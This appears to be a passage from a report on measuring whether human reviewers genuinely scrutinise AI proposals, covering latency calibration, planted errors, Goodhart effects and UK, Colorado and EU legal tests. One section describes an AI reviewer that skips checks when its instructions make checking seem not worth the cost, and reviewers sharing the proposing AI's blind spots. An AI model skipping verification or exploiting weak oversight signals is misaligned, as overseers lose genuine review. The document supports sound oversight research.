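Assigning users to the two modes at random would deal with most of these problems, provided the analysis counted all sessions and not only the flagged ones. To study speed, Anthropic could compare how long people took to approve harmful commands with how long they took to approve similar but harmless ones. Claude Code can already log these times, so the main work would be finding commands that were similar enough.

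## Reading the signals together and keeping them honest

Approval times, disagreement rates and records of opened files are much easier to collect than results from planted errors, but nobody knows in advance how closely they follow the detection rate. An organisation can calibrate these signals by checking how reviewers behaved on proposals it knows were bad.

Suppose the invented team answered 50 of its 100 planted errors quickly, in less than the 144-second reading floor, and the other 50 slowly.

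| | Planted errors | Stopped | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 50 | 5 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| Slow | 50 | 25 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

Latency is clearly informative for this team, since the gap is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 55. The slow reviewers were not simply rejecting more of everything. The team stops 240 good proposals a month, and even if all of them came from its roughly 3,200 slow reviews, they would account for less than 8% of those reviews.

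But the team still approved half of the planted errors that it reviewed slowly. Approval times alone had wrongly suggested that the team catches nearly all the bad proposals it examines. Of the 70 errors the team missed, it approved 45 quickly and 25 slowly. An analyst who relied on approval times would have counted those 25 as properly reviewed.

The outcome data match the results from the planted errors. If reviewers also answer half of the 200 real bad proposals quickly, then at these detection rates they approve 90 bad proposals quickly and 50 slowly. The organisation found the same split when it traced the outcomes of a later month.

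About a third of ordinary proposals get a slow review, compared with half of the planted errors, probably because reviewers slow down when something looks wrong. If so, some reviews were slow because the reviewer had noticed the error, so making everybody take longer wouldn't raise detection all the way to 50%.

The same method works for the other signals. On this team, the slow reviews are also the ones where reviewers opened the evidence, so the evidence-opening rate adds almost no information beyond latency. It would become useful if some reviewers started spending four minutes on a review without opening the evidence.

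Some signals are nearly useless. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted errors among the AI's outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, a d′ of about 1.1. But they revised their own ratings about equally often whether the AI's output was wrong (21%) or right (17%), so an analyst who saw only the revisions would have had little sign that the experts were noticing the errors.

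### Why each kind of work needs its own calibration

The hypothetical team's result could come entirely from mixing two kinds of work. Suppose 45 of the planted errors were in supplier payments and 55 in customer refunds.

| | Quick: stopped / planted | Slow: stopped / planted |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 3 / 5 | 24 / 40 |
| Refunds | 2 / 45 | 1 / 10 |

The totals are the same as before, but the team now stops 60% of the bad payments at either speed and hardly any of the bad refunds. It tends to review payments slowly and refunds quickly. Slowing down the refund reviews might achieve very little if nobody on the team knows what a bad refund looks like. With only five quick payments, the tester would need to plant many more errors to be sure of the catch rate for them, which is the main drawback of calibrating each kind of work separately.

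Educational testers have the same difficulty with thresholds. Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing*, warn that a single time limit for every question doesn't account for differences such as how much there is to read. Choosing a limit by looking for the gap between two humps in the distribution of response times tends to set it too high, so real attempts are counted as guesses.

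For some tasks, no response-time threshold works. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* compared accuracy with response time on 11 questions. Only two had an identifiable threshold. One was 6 seconds and picked out one person, and the other was 8 seconds and picked out eight. On most of the questions, many of the very fast answers were right. An organisation that finds this pattern in its own reviews should stop using response time for that kind of work.

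Calibration also goes out of date. A new version of the AI may make different mistakes or describe its proposals more persuasively, and an approval time that once indicated careful reading may no longer do so.

### Patterns and what to check next

No pattern in the log has only one explanation, so each one is mainly a reason to make a particular check.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next check |
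|---|---|---|
| Quick, unopened and never rejected | Rubber-stamping, unless the proposals are trivial or the reviewer saw the material earlier | Plant a few easy errors |
| Slow but never rejected | Lack of skill or authority, idle screens, or a very good AI system | Plant easy and hard errors, ask reviewers what the evidence showed, and find out whether anyone has upheld a refusal |
| Many rejections with low accuracy | An unclear standard, general distrust of the AI, or a quota | Have experts re-examine the rejections along with some random approvals, and compare the reviewers' reasons |
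| Disagreement falling while the AI's error rate is steady | Growing habit, or disagreement that has moved somewhere the log doesn't cover | Compare detection of planted errors with earlier months, and count interruptions |
| Disagreement falling because the AI improved | Fewer bad proposals to reject | Confirm the lower error rate by reviewing a random sample again, and keep planting errors |

The last two patterns look identical in the approval log, but a little arithmetic helps to separate them:

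disagreement rate = detection rate × share of bad proposals + false rejection rate × share of good proposals

For the invented team, the disagreement rate is 0.6% + 2.4% = 3%. If the AI improves until only 1% of its proposals are bad, the rate falls only to 2.7%. Even if the AI stops making mistakes, the rate stays at about 2.4%, because most of the team's rejections were already mistaken. A fall to 1.5% would therefore mean that the reviewers had changed, or that something other than accuracy, such as clearer writing, had made the proposals easier to accept.

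People can also start expressing disagreement outside the approval log, as experienced Claude Code users may have done by interrupting the agent more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites another finding from Anthropic's study of those users, that agents check in with the user more often as tasks become more complex. Users' answers to the agent's questions can also show disagreement, but only about what the agent asked.

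### Proposed sets of indicators

Several papers from 2026 propose indicators for human review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which covers AI models that write, defend and test software, pairs each of seven conditions for effective oversight with a measure. Hsu and colleagues list the evidence a bank would need to claim that people really approve an agent's actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) look for signs that a reviewer is getting worse over time. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) includes a shorter list of indicators in a general framework for just AI.

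| | Time | Disagreement | Evidence | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanem | Median review time against the time available | Override rate against the AI's measured error rate | Missing fields in decision records | Share caught, over time and without AI help |
| Hsu and colleagues | Distribution of approval times | Edit and rejection rates | Whether the screen shows the affected resource and the consequences | Share caught, with the action blocked |
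| Mitchell and colleagues | Whether reviews get shorter, or fail to get longer as the work gets more complex | Whether acceptance rises with fatigue | Whether the reviewer asks for more when the stakes rise | Misses that trigger a break, rotation or retraining |
| Ahn | Time spent on reviews | Rejection and correction rates, with reasons | None listed | None listed |

Ghanem's list is the broadest, since it also covers whether reviewers are independent of the team that built the AI and how long a practice shutdown takes. But one of its measures, comparing the override rate with the AI's error rate, can mislead. The invented team rejects 3% of proposals and 2% are bad, so by this measure it would appear to review well, even though 240 of its 300 rejections are wrong and it misses 140 bad proposals. Ghanem's argument that someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing is stronger,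 provided they have done enough reviews to rule out luck.

Ahn warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean oversight is good, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. The bail judges, for example, overrode the algorithm often and mostly made things worse.

The financial proposal keeps its metrics separate instead of combining them into one score, and sets the minimum acceptable results before testing starts. The same approach seems right for measuring reviewers, because an average of review time, files opened and problems caught would give a good score to a team that takes its time and opens every file but catches nothing.

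Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring whether the agent's style changes as its reviewer tires, which the other lists omit. If the agent's summaries become more confident and easier to skim, a rising approval rate may partly reflect more persuasive summaries. They present this as a new idea, and nobody seems to have tested it on real review queues. All of these lists are reasoned proposals, and the case for using any one indicator in a particular workplace still depends on calibration.

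### When a signal becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Calibration makes this problem worse in one respect, because an organisation that learns slow reviews catch five times as many errors will be tempted to require slow reviews.

Suppose the invented team's software disables the "approve" button for the first 144 seconds. The 6,790 approvals that used to take 5 seconds each now take at least 144, which adds about 262 paid hours a month. Reviewers who don't want to read will spend that time waiting or answering email. The organisation also loses its best signal, review time, because every review now counts as slow. The calibration table therefore gives a detection rate of 50%, while the true rate may still be 30%.

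A rejection quota does direct harm by blocking good proposals. If the team must reject 5% of proposals and picks the extra 200 at random from those it would have approved, it stops about 3 more bad proposals and 197 more good ones. Requiring reviewers to open every file before they approve leads them to open files without reading them, so the evidence-opening rate reaches 100% even though some evidence goes unread.

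Hospitals have similarly tried requiring reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) studied two Saudi hospitals where doctors who overrode a drug-safety alert had to pick a reason from a menu. They overrode 4.2 million alerts, or 95%. In 38% of the overrides they picked "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43% "physician approved override", which only restates what happened. Doctors were also prompted to type a reason, but few typed anything, and 68% of the entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

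Those reasons are useless as a record of judgment, but many of the decisions behind them were sound. A hospital could learn more from having pharmacists review a small sample of overrides than from four million menu choices. Pharmacists examined 307 of the overrides and found 79% appropriate. That figure doesn't describe overrides in general, because the sample included similar numbers from most types of alert, while four in five of all alerts were about duplicate drugs. For new drug allergies, only 43% of the sampled overrides were appropriate.

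Drivers of partially automated cars quickly learn to satisfy the system that monitors their attention. They must keep watching the road, but for years Tesla's Autopilot checked this only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a study by the road-safety institute and MIT of 14 people who used Autopilot for the first time over a month. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, not to pay more attention. Cameras showed that around the time of each warning they were looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more than before.

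The sensor also wrongly warned careful drivers. About half of the 3,858 warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

Other drivers avoided the nudging by hanging a weight on the wheel. Digital Trends reported on a Consumer Reports test in which the car registered a small weighted chain as a driver's hand and couldn't detect whether anyone was in the driver's seat. American regulators forced the maker of one such device, Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it there, but according to the Dallas Express others remained on sale, often for $30 to $100, under names such as "cellphone holder". Some other carmakers used cameras to check whether the driver was looking at the road. A camera is harder to fool because it measures something closer to attention. For the same reason, a test with planted errors is harder to fool than a timer.

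### Cigna's productivity dashboard

Cigna's doctors faced a target that pushed them in the opposite direction. Besides the bulk denials described earlier, they reviewed individual cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. For *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) obtained the monthly dashboards that Cigna used to track this work in early 2022. Cigna shared the dashboards with more than 70 of its doctors, who could all see each other's figures.

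Each type of case had a "handle time", such as four minutes for a prior authorization. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took. Debby Day, a doctor who worked there for more than 15 years, said it was the maximum they were supposed to take. The dashboard also had a figure that the reporters could reproduce for 87% of the doctors with a simple formula:

score = total handle time of all the cases decided / time worked

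All but one of the other scores came within 1 to 2 percentage points. Under this formula, a doctor who worked all day on prior authorizations and spent eight minutes on each could never score above 50%, no matter how many mistakes they caught.

In 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and said it could fire her if she failed. At four minutes a case, 70% means 84 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 5.7 minutes. This was slightly below the median for Cigna's doctors. Day said she was slow because she was finding errors in the nurses' files. In one case the nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip. According to Day, her bosses would not tell her how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions. She and another former Cigna doctor said colleagues used the term "click and close" for copying the nurse's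 wording and moving on.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said that it doesn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, that it had never heard of "click and close", and that it used the dashboard mainly to make sure it had enough doctors. It also said that the reporters' copy was inaccurate, without specifying how, and that it was reassessing how it used the dashboard because of "inadvertent confusion". Cigna acknowledged that managers might use the figure as one data point about an unusually slow doctor, but it denied that pay depended on handle times or denials. A 2019 email from Day's boss complicates that denial by listing transaction volume among the factors in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

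The two sides also disagree about which decision the pressure favoured. Cigna said approving everything would be much faster, since a denial requires a deeper review and a letter. Another former Cigna doctor said denials were quicker because the nurse had already written the justification. Comparing the company's decision times for approvals and denials could settle this.

A dashboard like this uses the same data that a check for rushed review would use. If Cigna had instead compared each doctor's speed with the share of that doctor's decisions that a second doctor overturned, it could have learned whether Day's extra minutes were worth paying for.

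### Whose figures, and who sees them

Figures for individual reviewers can reveal somebody who approves everything, which a team average can hide. Each reviewer has hundreds of approval times a month, enough for a very precise median. But the calibration comes from the whole team, and ten planted errors per person are too few to show whether a particular quick reviewer is careless or expert.

Welling and colleagues found something similar when they simulated tests in which some people guessed. Adjusting for each person's overall effort didn't remove the bias in comparisons between groups. Setting aside individual answers that were too fast worked much better. By analogy, an organisation may do better to have suspicious reviews checked again than to label reviewers as suspicious.

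It seems reasonable for managers to see team figures and for reviewers to see their own privately. If one reviewer's figure is extreme enough to need explaining, the first step should be a conversation and some extra planted errors. Ahn insists that organisations must not penalise people for disagreeing with the system, and a public ranking can penalise them even if nobody intends it to.

Organisations also have to decide how much to tell reviewers. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but it doesn't last when the signal has visible consequences. The Tesla drivers, for example, learned how long they could ignore a warning without being told. Reviewers have a strong claim to know what the software records, why, and who can see it. The organisation can still keep the planted errors secret, and Ghanem recommends treating test sets as sensitive and rotating them. Exact time thresholds are also worth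 keeping secret, as long as they don't trigger anything reviewers can see.

Collecting these signals is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer can easily reuse the data for performance reviews. Ahn lists the usual protections for logs, including access controls, limits on how the data is used, retention periods, anonymisation and encryption. Anonymisation offers little protection in a team of ten, where colleagues can recognise each other by their working hours. Collecting less data helps more. The signals in this report require only the times at which a proposal appeared and the reviewer decided, the files the reviewer opened and the decision, not webcams, keystrokes or screen recordings. Once an analyst has calibrated a period's data, the organisation can usually delete the named records and keep the totals, unless it has to preserve the records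 for appeals or investigations.

### What to do with a bad result

A low detection rate is more often a reason to change the work than to blame the reviewers. The calibration table can help the team decide where to start. The team missed 45 errors in quick reviews, which suggests a problem with the volume of work or the habits it creates. Skill or evidence is the more likely problem for the 25 errors it missed in slow reviews.

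Reviewers who see fewer proposals can spend longer on each. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that approval requests make review worse when they come too often or under time pressure, and *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* likewise recommends a higher threshold for triggering drug alerts. Suppose the invented team reviews only its riskiest 4,000 proposals, which include 160 of the 200 bad ones. Reading them takes 200 hours a month instead of 500. To stop as many bad proposals as before, the team has to catch 38% of those 160. If every review is slow and slow reviews still catch half, it stops 80.

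The objection is that the other 40 bad proposals go through without review. That may be acceptable if they are easy to undo, and Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important test of what an AI system may do alone. People would set limits in advance and then audit a sample of the actions taken within them. Ghanem predicts that at high volume this will catch more errors than having people approve every action, but offers it as a hypothesis for others to test. Risk scoring can also fail unnoticed, so the sample has to include some actions that the score rated safe.

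Slowly reviewing each of the 6,790 proposals that the team now approves in 5 seconds would take about 330 extra hours. If that raised detection to 50%, the team would stop 40 more bad proposals a month. At $60 an hour, stopping each one would cost about $495, which is barely worth it when a bad payment loses $500. It would be much better to use the extra time on large or difficult proposals, though it achieves little if people don't use it to read. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. These measures are sensible, but they also cost money, and rotation can move people away from the work they know best.

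Showing reviewers better evidence, with the decisive items side by side, makes each check easier and could help them catch errors they miss even when they look. Grouping related actions also helps reviewers judge whether the actions make sense together. The risk is that the organisation will add explanations instead of evidence. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users rarely study explanations in detail, and that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. Better evidence won't help a reviewer who approves in 5 seconds unless the crucial fact is visible at a glance.

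**Automated review.** Software doesn't get tired. Ordinary code can check for problems like duplicate invoice numbers, and an AI reviewer can check for more. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI system that screens every case in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, and directs staff to specific likely errors before officials authorise payment. The system can't flag an error that the submitted documents don't reveal. The simulation assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. The invented team catches only half of the planted errors even when it takes its time, so it might benefit much less.

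AI reviewers can also skip checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model check AI-written drafts, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. In almost every review, the model checked either all the figures or none, and it switched between the two near the break-even point. It caught every error in the figures it checked. With the same time values and the invented team's 2% error rate, such a reviewer would probably skip checking most proposals. This is much easier to fix in an AI reviewer than in people, because changing its instructions would work within minutes.

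A more stubborn problem is that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the proposal. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this:

ρ = share of the proposing AI's own errors that the reviewer misses / share of independently planted errors that it misses

A ρ of 1 means that the reviewer and the proposing AI fail independently. If an automated reviewer misses 10% of the errors planted by a tester but 25% of the proposing AI's own errors, ρ is 2.5, and the planted errors make the reviewer look far safer than it is. Using a reviewer model from another company may not lower ρ much, because different companies train on much of the same public data. The same ratio can be calculated for human reviewers, whose mistakes may also start to resemble the AI's if they always read its answer before forming their own.

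## What regulators accept as evidence of real review

An organisation may also have to show a regulator that its reviewers exercise judgment. Under several laws, a decision in which people play only a token part counts as automated and brings extra duties. In the UK, an employer whose managers approve a tool's rejections without considering them must offer applicants an explanation, a chance to respond and a human review. Those duties don't apply if the managers consider every application.

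California will make a similar distinction from January 1, 2027, when its rules start to cover tools that make significant decisions about people without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions correspond roughly to skill, attention and authority. They also give businesses a strong reason to describe their review as real, so what regulators accept as proof matters a great deal.

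### The UK's test

Under article 22A of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data-protection law, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament added this wording in 2025, but the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had long told organisations that rubber-stamping a decision was not enough human involvement.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment tools, treats involvement as meaningful when a person with the authority, discretion and competence to change a decision can really influence it before it takes effect. Involvement does not count as meaningful if the person simply applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate.

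Most of the employers the ICO examined thought their hiring decisions were not solely automated. They told hiring managers to review candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select people for the next stage by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of weaker candidates. It concluded that these employers were, in practice, making solely automated decisions.

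One ICO case study involves a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green and also shows the manager the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one.

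The test therefore applies to each decision rather than to the process as a whole. Suppose the invented team's proposals were recommendations about job applicants. The 6,790 that it approves in 5 seconds without opening anything would probably count as automated, while the other 3,210 might not, even though the same people handle both in the same queue and with the same authority. An average evidence-opening rate would hide this difference. An employer should calculate latency and evidence-opening rates separately for each colour or score band, and examine the band with the most rejections most closely.

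A manager might reply that red candidates are so obviously unsuitable that a glance is enough. The case study doesn't cover whether the rejections were correct. An employer could test the claim by giving a few strong, invented applications a red score and checking whether managers overrule it. If they do, a glance is enough to catch at least some wrong scores, though a regulator could still object that the manager ignored most of the application.

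Employers can't count the work of the people who built the scoring system as human review. The ICO says that choosing the criteria in advance isn't enough, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. An employer must either involve a person meaningfully in every decision about a candidate or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law requires.

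The safeguards include a right to human intervention, which is a review that the affected person can demand after the decision. Human involvement, by contrast, happens while the decision is being made. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer should see the original facts and anything new that the person provides, and the organisation should keep a record of the review. The organisation normally has one month to respond. The ICO published this guidance as a draft on March 31, 2026, and it was still a draft in June.

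Spot checks don't satisfy the right to intervention, because the affected person has to be able to start the review. Reviewing a random sample of approvals again is a good way to measure errors, but it doesn't replace responding to people who complain. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often requested reviews change decisions. As with insurance appeals, that rate is weak evidence about the cases of people who don't request a review.

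The ICO's advice for auditors, *Human review*, comes closer to the signals in this report. It tells organisations to log each override of an AI decision with the reasons for it, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload and the training and independence to challenge the system. It also calls for a test plan with a sample size, target accuracy rates and an acceptable tolerance. Each organisation chooses these numbers, and they seem to concern the AI's accuracy rather than the reviewers'.

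The invented team's override log would contain 300 entries and omit the 9,700 approvals, including all 140 bad proposals that got through. A separate part of the same advice, about errors that reviewers introduce, recommends logging review decisions and the considerations behind them. An organisation that reads only the first part could easily log overrides and leave out approvals.

The ICO lists "mystery shopping" only as an option, and describes it as giving "deliberately misleading information" if the human disagrees with the AI. Taken literally, that would test whether reviewers stick to a correct objection under pressure. The ICO probably means supplying misleading information to see whether the human disagrees. Both tests would be useful, but only the second measures the detection rate.

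### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act can apply to a tool even if a person reviews every output. The state passed the act in May 2026 to replace a 2024 law that never took effect. It covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and several other matters. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), the act's duties apply whenever a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

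Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the central provision, under which a score, rank, recommendation or similar output about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". So if a recruiter saw the score, the state assumes it affected the decision unless the employer shows otherwise.

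Under the adopted text, an employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding made "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" other than the tool's output, and that they "had the time reasonably necessary" for it, along with the authority and the subject-matter expertise. The employer can also show that it "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology).

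The rules illustrate this with a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. In Staney's variation, the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, so there is no independent review to prove.

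Suppose the manager read the samples on Monday, interviewed the candidates on Tuesday and first saw the scores on Wednesday. Notes from Monday and Tuesday are strong evidence of independence because the scores couldn't have influenced them, as in any design where the reviewer answers first. If the scores were on the dashboard from the start, the same notes would be much weaker evidence. So the employer needs a log of when the score first appeared as well as when the manager opened the samples.

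Good interview notes also don't cover the applicants who were never interviewed. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer that has a tool rank several hundred applications and then mainly interviews the highest scorers. The ranking may have materially influenced the outcome even if every interview was thorough. The low-ranked applicants are in a similar position to the red candidates in the UK.

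An earlier draft, from October, had a narrower presumption that applied only when the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it, according to Jackson Lewis' *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the draft confused correlation with causation, since the presumption would also cover a trained reviewer who reached the same answer independently (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

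Crenshaw was right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. A perfect reviewer would approve 9,800 of the invented team's 10,000 proposals, because that many are good. The adopted text no longer seems to require agreement to trigger the presumption, and disagreement helps to rebut it. This partly answers the objection, since the rule no longer singles out reviewers who agree. But the presumption also covers more decisions, and an honest reviewer who happens to agree still has to prove independence.

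The employer is best placed to prove that the review was real, because it can log how long the manager took and which files they opened, and a rejected applicant can't see either. But an employer that kept no log may be unable to rebut the presumption even if its manager was careful, and a full log may be enough to rebut it when the manager was careless.

The item about contrary decisions could also cause problems if it covers more than the decision in dispute. It makes sense for that decision, because a manager who rejected somebody the tool had recommended plainly didn't just follow the tool. But if an employer's other decisions count too, the disagreement rate becomes legal evidence, and even the random team, which rejects by lottery, could cite 300 contrary decisions a month.

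The August proposal, the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), is more useful for designing a log. Its factors to consider include whether the decision-maker saw "the primary evidence, or only the ADMT output", which is almost exactly what the complete-check rate measures.

### What follows if the presumption stands

The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated. If the law covers it, the employer has 30 days after rejecting a candidate to explain the tool's role. The candidate can ask for more information, which the employer must supply within 15 days, or ask for a human to review the decision. According to Staney, the employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it.

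Companies can decline a review that isn't commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the relevant factors include the possible harm to the consumer, the cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses must support its decision with specific evidence.

People at the October 26 hearing on the rules disagreed about how to judge these later reviews. One question, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), was whether to look at the independence and quality of the review or at whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Independence and quality seem the better test for a single case, since a genuine review of a sound rejection will uphold it. But if a reviewer never changes an outcome over hundreds of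 cases, that needs an explanation.

None of this is enforceable yet. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law. Its claims are based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Both sides then asked for a pause. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that the resulting order prevents Attorney General Phil Weiser from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

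The order also applies to the replacement law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says that xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to make its request, which would be December 17 if the period started on November 19. xAI might not file at all. The rules still need a formal opinion from the attorney general and must be published, and they become final 20 days after publication. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

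### The European Union and the Uber ruling

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have serious effects on people. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied it to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found the human involvement little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown how qualified the reviewers were, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person before deactivating their accounts.

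The ruling suggests that an organisation can lose just because it lacks records. A log of which trip data each reviewer opened, how long they had it open and the reasons they gave for their decision might not have changed the result, but it would have given the court evidence beyond Uber's description of its own process.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many recruitment and credit tools, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

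Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. Kupfer and colleagues tested a warning about errors, and it didn't significantly improve people's choices. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether reviewers accept wrong outputs, so a provider could display a notice about automation bias and train every user on it without knowing how often they catch errors.

The Act's one numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes the first one misses. If each independently stops 30% of false matches, together they stop 51%, but if the second usually defers to the first, they stop only slightly more than 30%.

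These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, moves the start to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

### From legal demands to signals

The legal tests use different words but ask for similar things, and the review log can supply at least partial evidence for each.

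| Legal demand | Signal that could support it | What the signal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful involvement in each decision (UK) | Latency and evidence-opening, split by score band | Whether a quick reviewer judged well or didn't judge |
| Independent analysis of other information (Colorado, California) | Decisive items opened before the decision, and a first answer recorded before the score appeared | Whether the reviewer understood what they opened |
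| Reasonable time (Colorado) or a manageable caseload (UK) | Latency against the reading floor, and hours available against hours needed | What the reviewer did with the time |
| Authority to change the outcome (all four) | Share of refusals that the organisation upheld | Whether reviewers expect trouble for refusing |
| Competence or expertise (all four) | Detection of hard planted errors | Whether the planted errors resemble real ones |
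| A contrary decision (Colorado) | Disagreement rate and override accuracy | Whether the refusals that matter happen |
| Awareness of automation bias (EU) | Switch fraction when the AI is right and when it is wrong | Whether people behave the same way outside the test |

Regulators can check most of these demands from documents alone. A job description shows authority, a certificate shows training and a staffing plan shows a manageable caseload. These documents describe what a reviewer could do. The detection rate most directly measures what reviewers actually stop, but the legal tests give it less attention than any other measure, and only the ICO's optional mystery shopping comes close to it.

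The invented team has qualified people with the power to refuse, a log of 300 overrides with reasons, and 2,910 approvals that took four minutes or more. This evidence might well satisfy an auditor who looked at the process as a whole, even though the team approves 70% of the bad proposals. The UK insists on looking at each decision, which would expose the quick approvals but not the errors that reviewers miss after reading everything.

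### Whether the law should set numbers

None of these tests sets a minimum review time, override rate or detection rate. Colorado calls for the time "reasonably necessary" for review, the ICO for a manageable caseload, and the AI Act for reviewers with competence, training and authority.

One argument for a numerical standard is that most of the employers the ICO examined believed their review was meaningful, and a vague standard did little to correct them. A numerical standard would let a reviewer refuse an impossible quota, and would let an applicant or a regulator establish a violation from the log alone. It would also settle, without years of litigation, whether 1.2 seconds a claim, the figure alleged against Cigna, amounts to a review.

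Lawmakers have set such numbers for other kinds of checking. Under American laboratory rules, a person who examines slides by eye for cancerous cells may read at most 100 in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to read that many, which averages nearly five minutes a slide. The EU requires extra training for airport screeners who score too low on projected threats, which in effect sets a minimum detection rate. But these workers do much the same task all day, so one number can suit nearly all of their work.

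The proposals that an AI system's reviewers see vary far more. A minimum review time that suits a loan application would be absurd for a shell command, and reviewers can wait out any timer without reading the proposal. A minimum override rate is worse, because a perfect reviewer would reject only the 200 bad proposals, or 2%, and would break a law that required 3%. The invented team would comply, even though 240 of its rejections were wrong.

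A detection floor is the most sensible of the three in principle, because it is based on what review is supposed to achieve. But the organisation would probably write its own tests, and could meet the floor by planting more easy errors. A regulator would have to supply or inspect the tests, which would require people who know each industry well enough.

Small organisations would also struggle to prove that they met the floor. A team that stops 60 of 100 planted errors has a 95% interval of 50% to 69%, which is just enough to meet a floor of 50%. A team that stops 7 of 10 has a higher score, but could fail the same legal test because its interval is 40% to 89%.

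A narrower rule might keep much of the benefit. Regulators could presume that nobody reviewed a decision if the approval took less time than a fast reader needs for the decisive items. The organisation could rebut this with evidence that the reviewer had seen the material earlier or could judge such cases at a glance. The rule would work like Colorado's presumption, but it would depend on the reviewer's behaviour instead of on whether a score was visible. For the invented team, with a floor of 144 seconds, the presumption would apply to the 6,790 quick approvals. The other 2,910 would not count as reviewed merely because they took longer.

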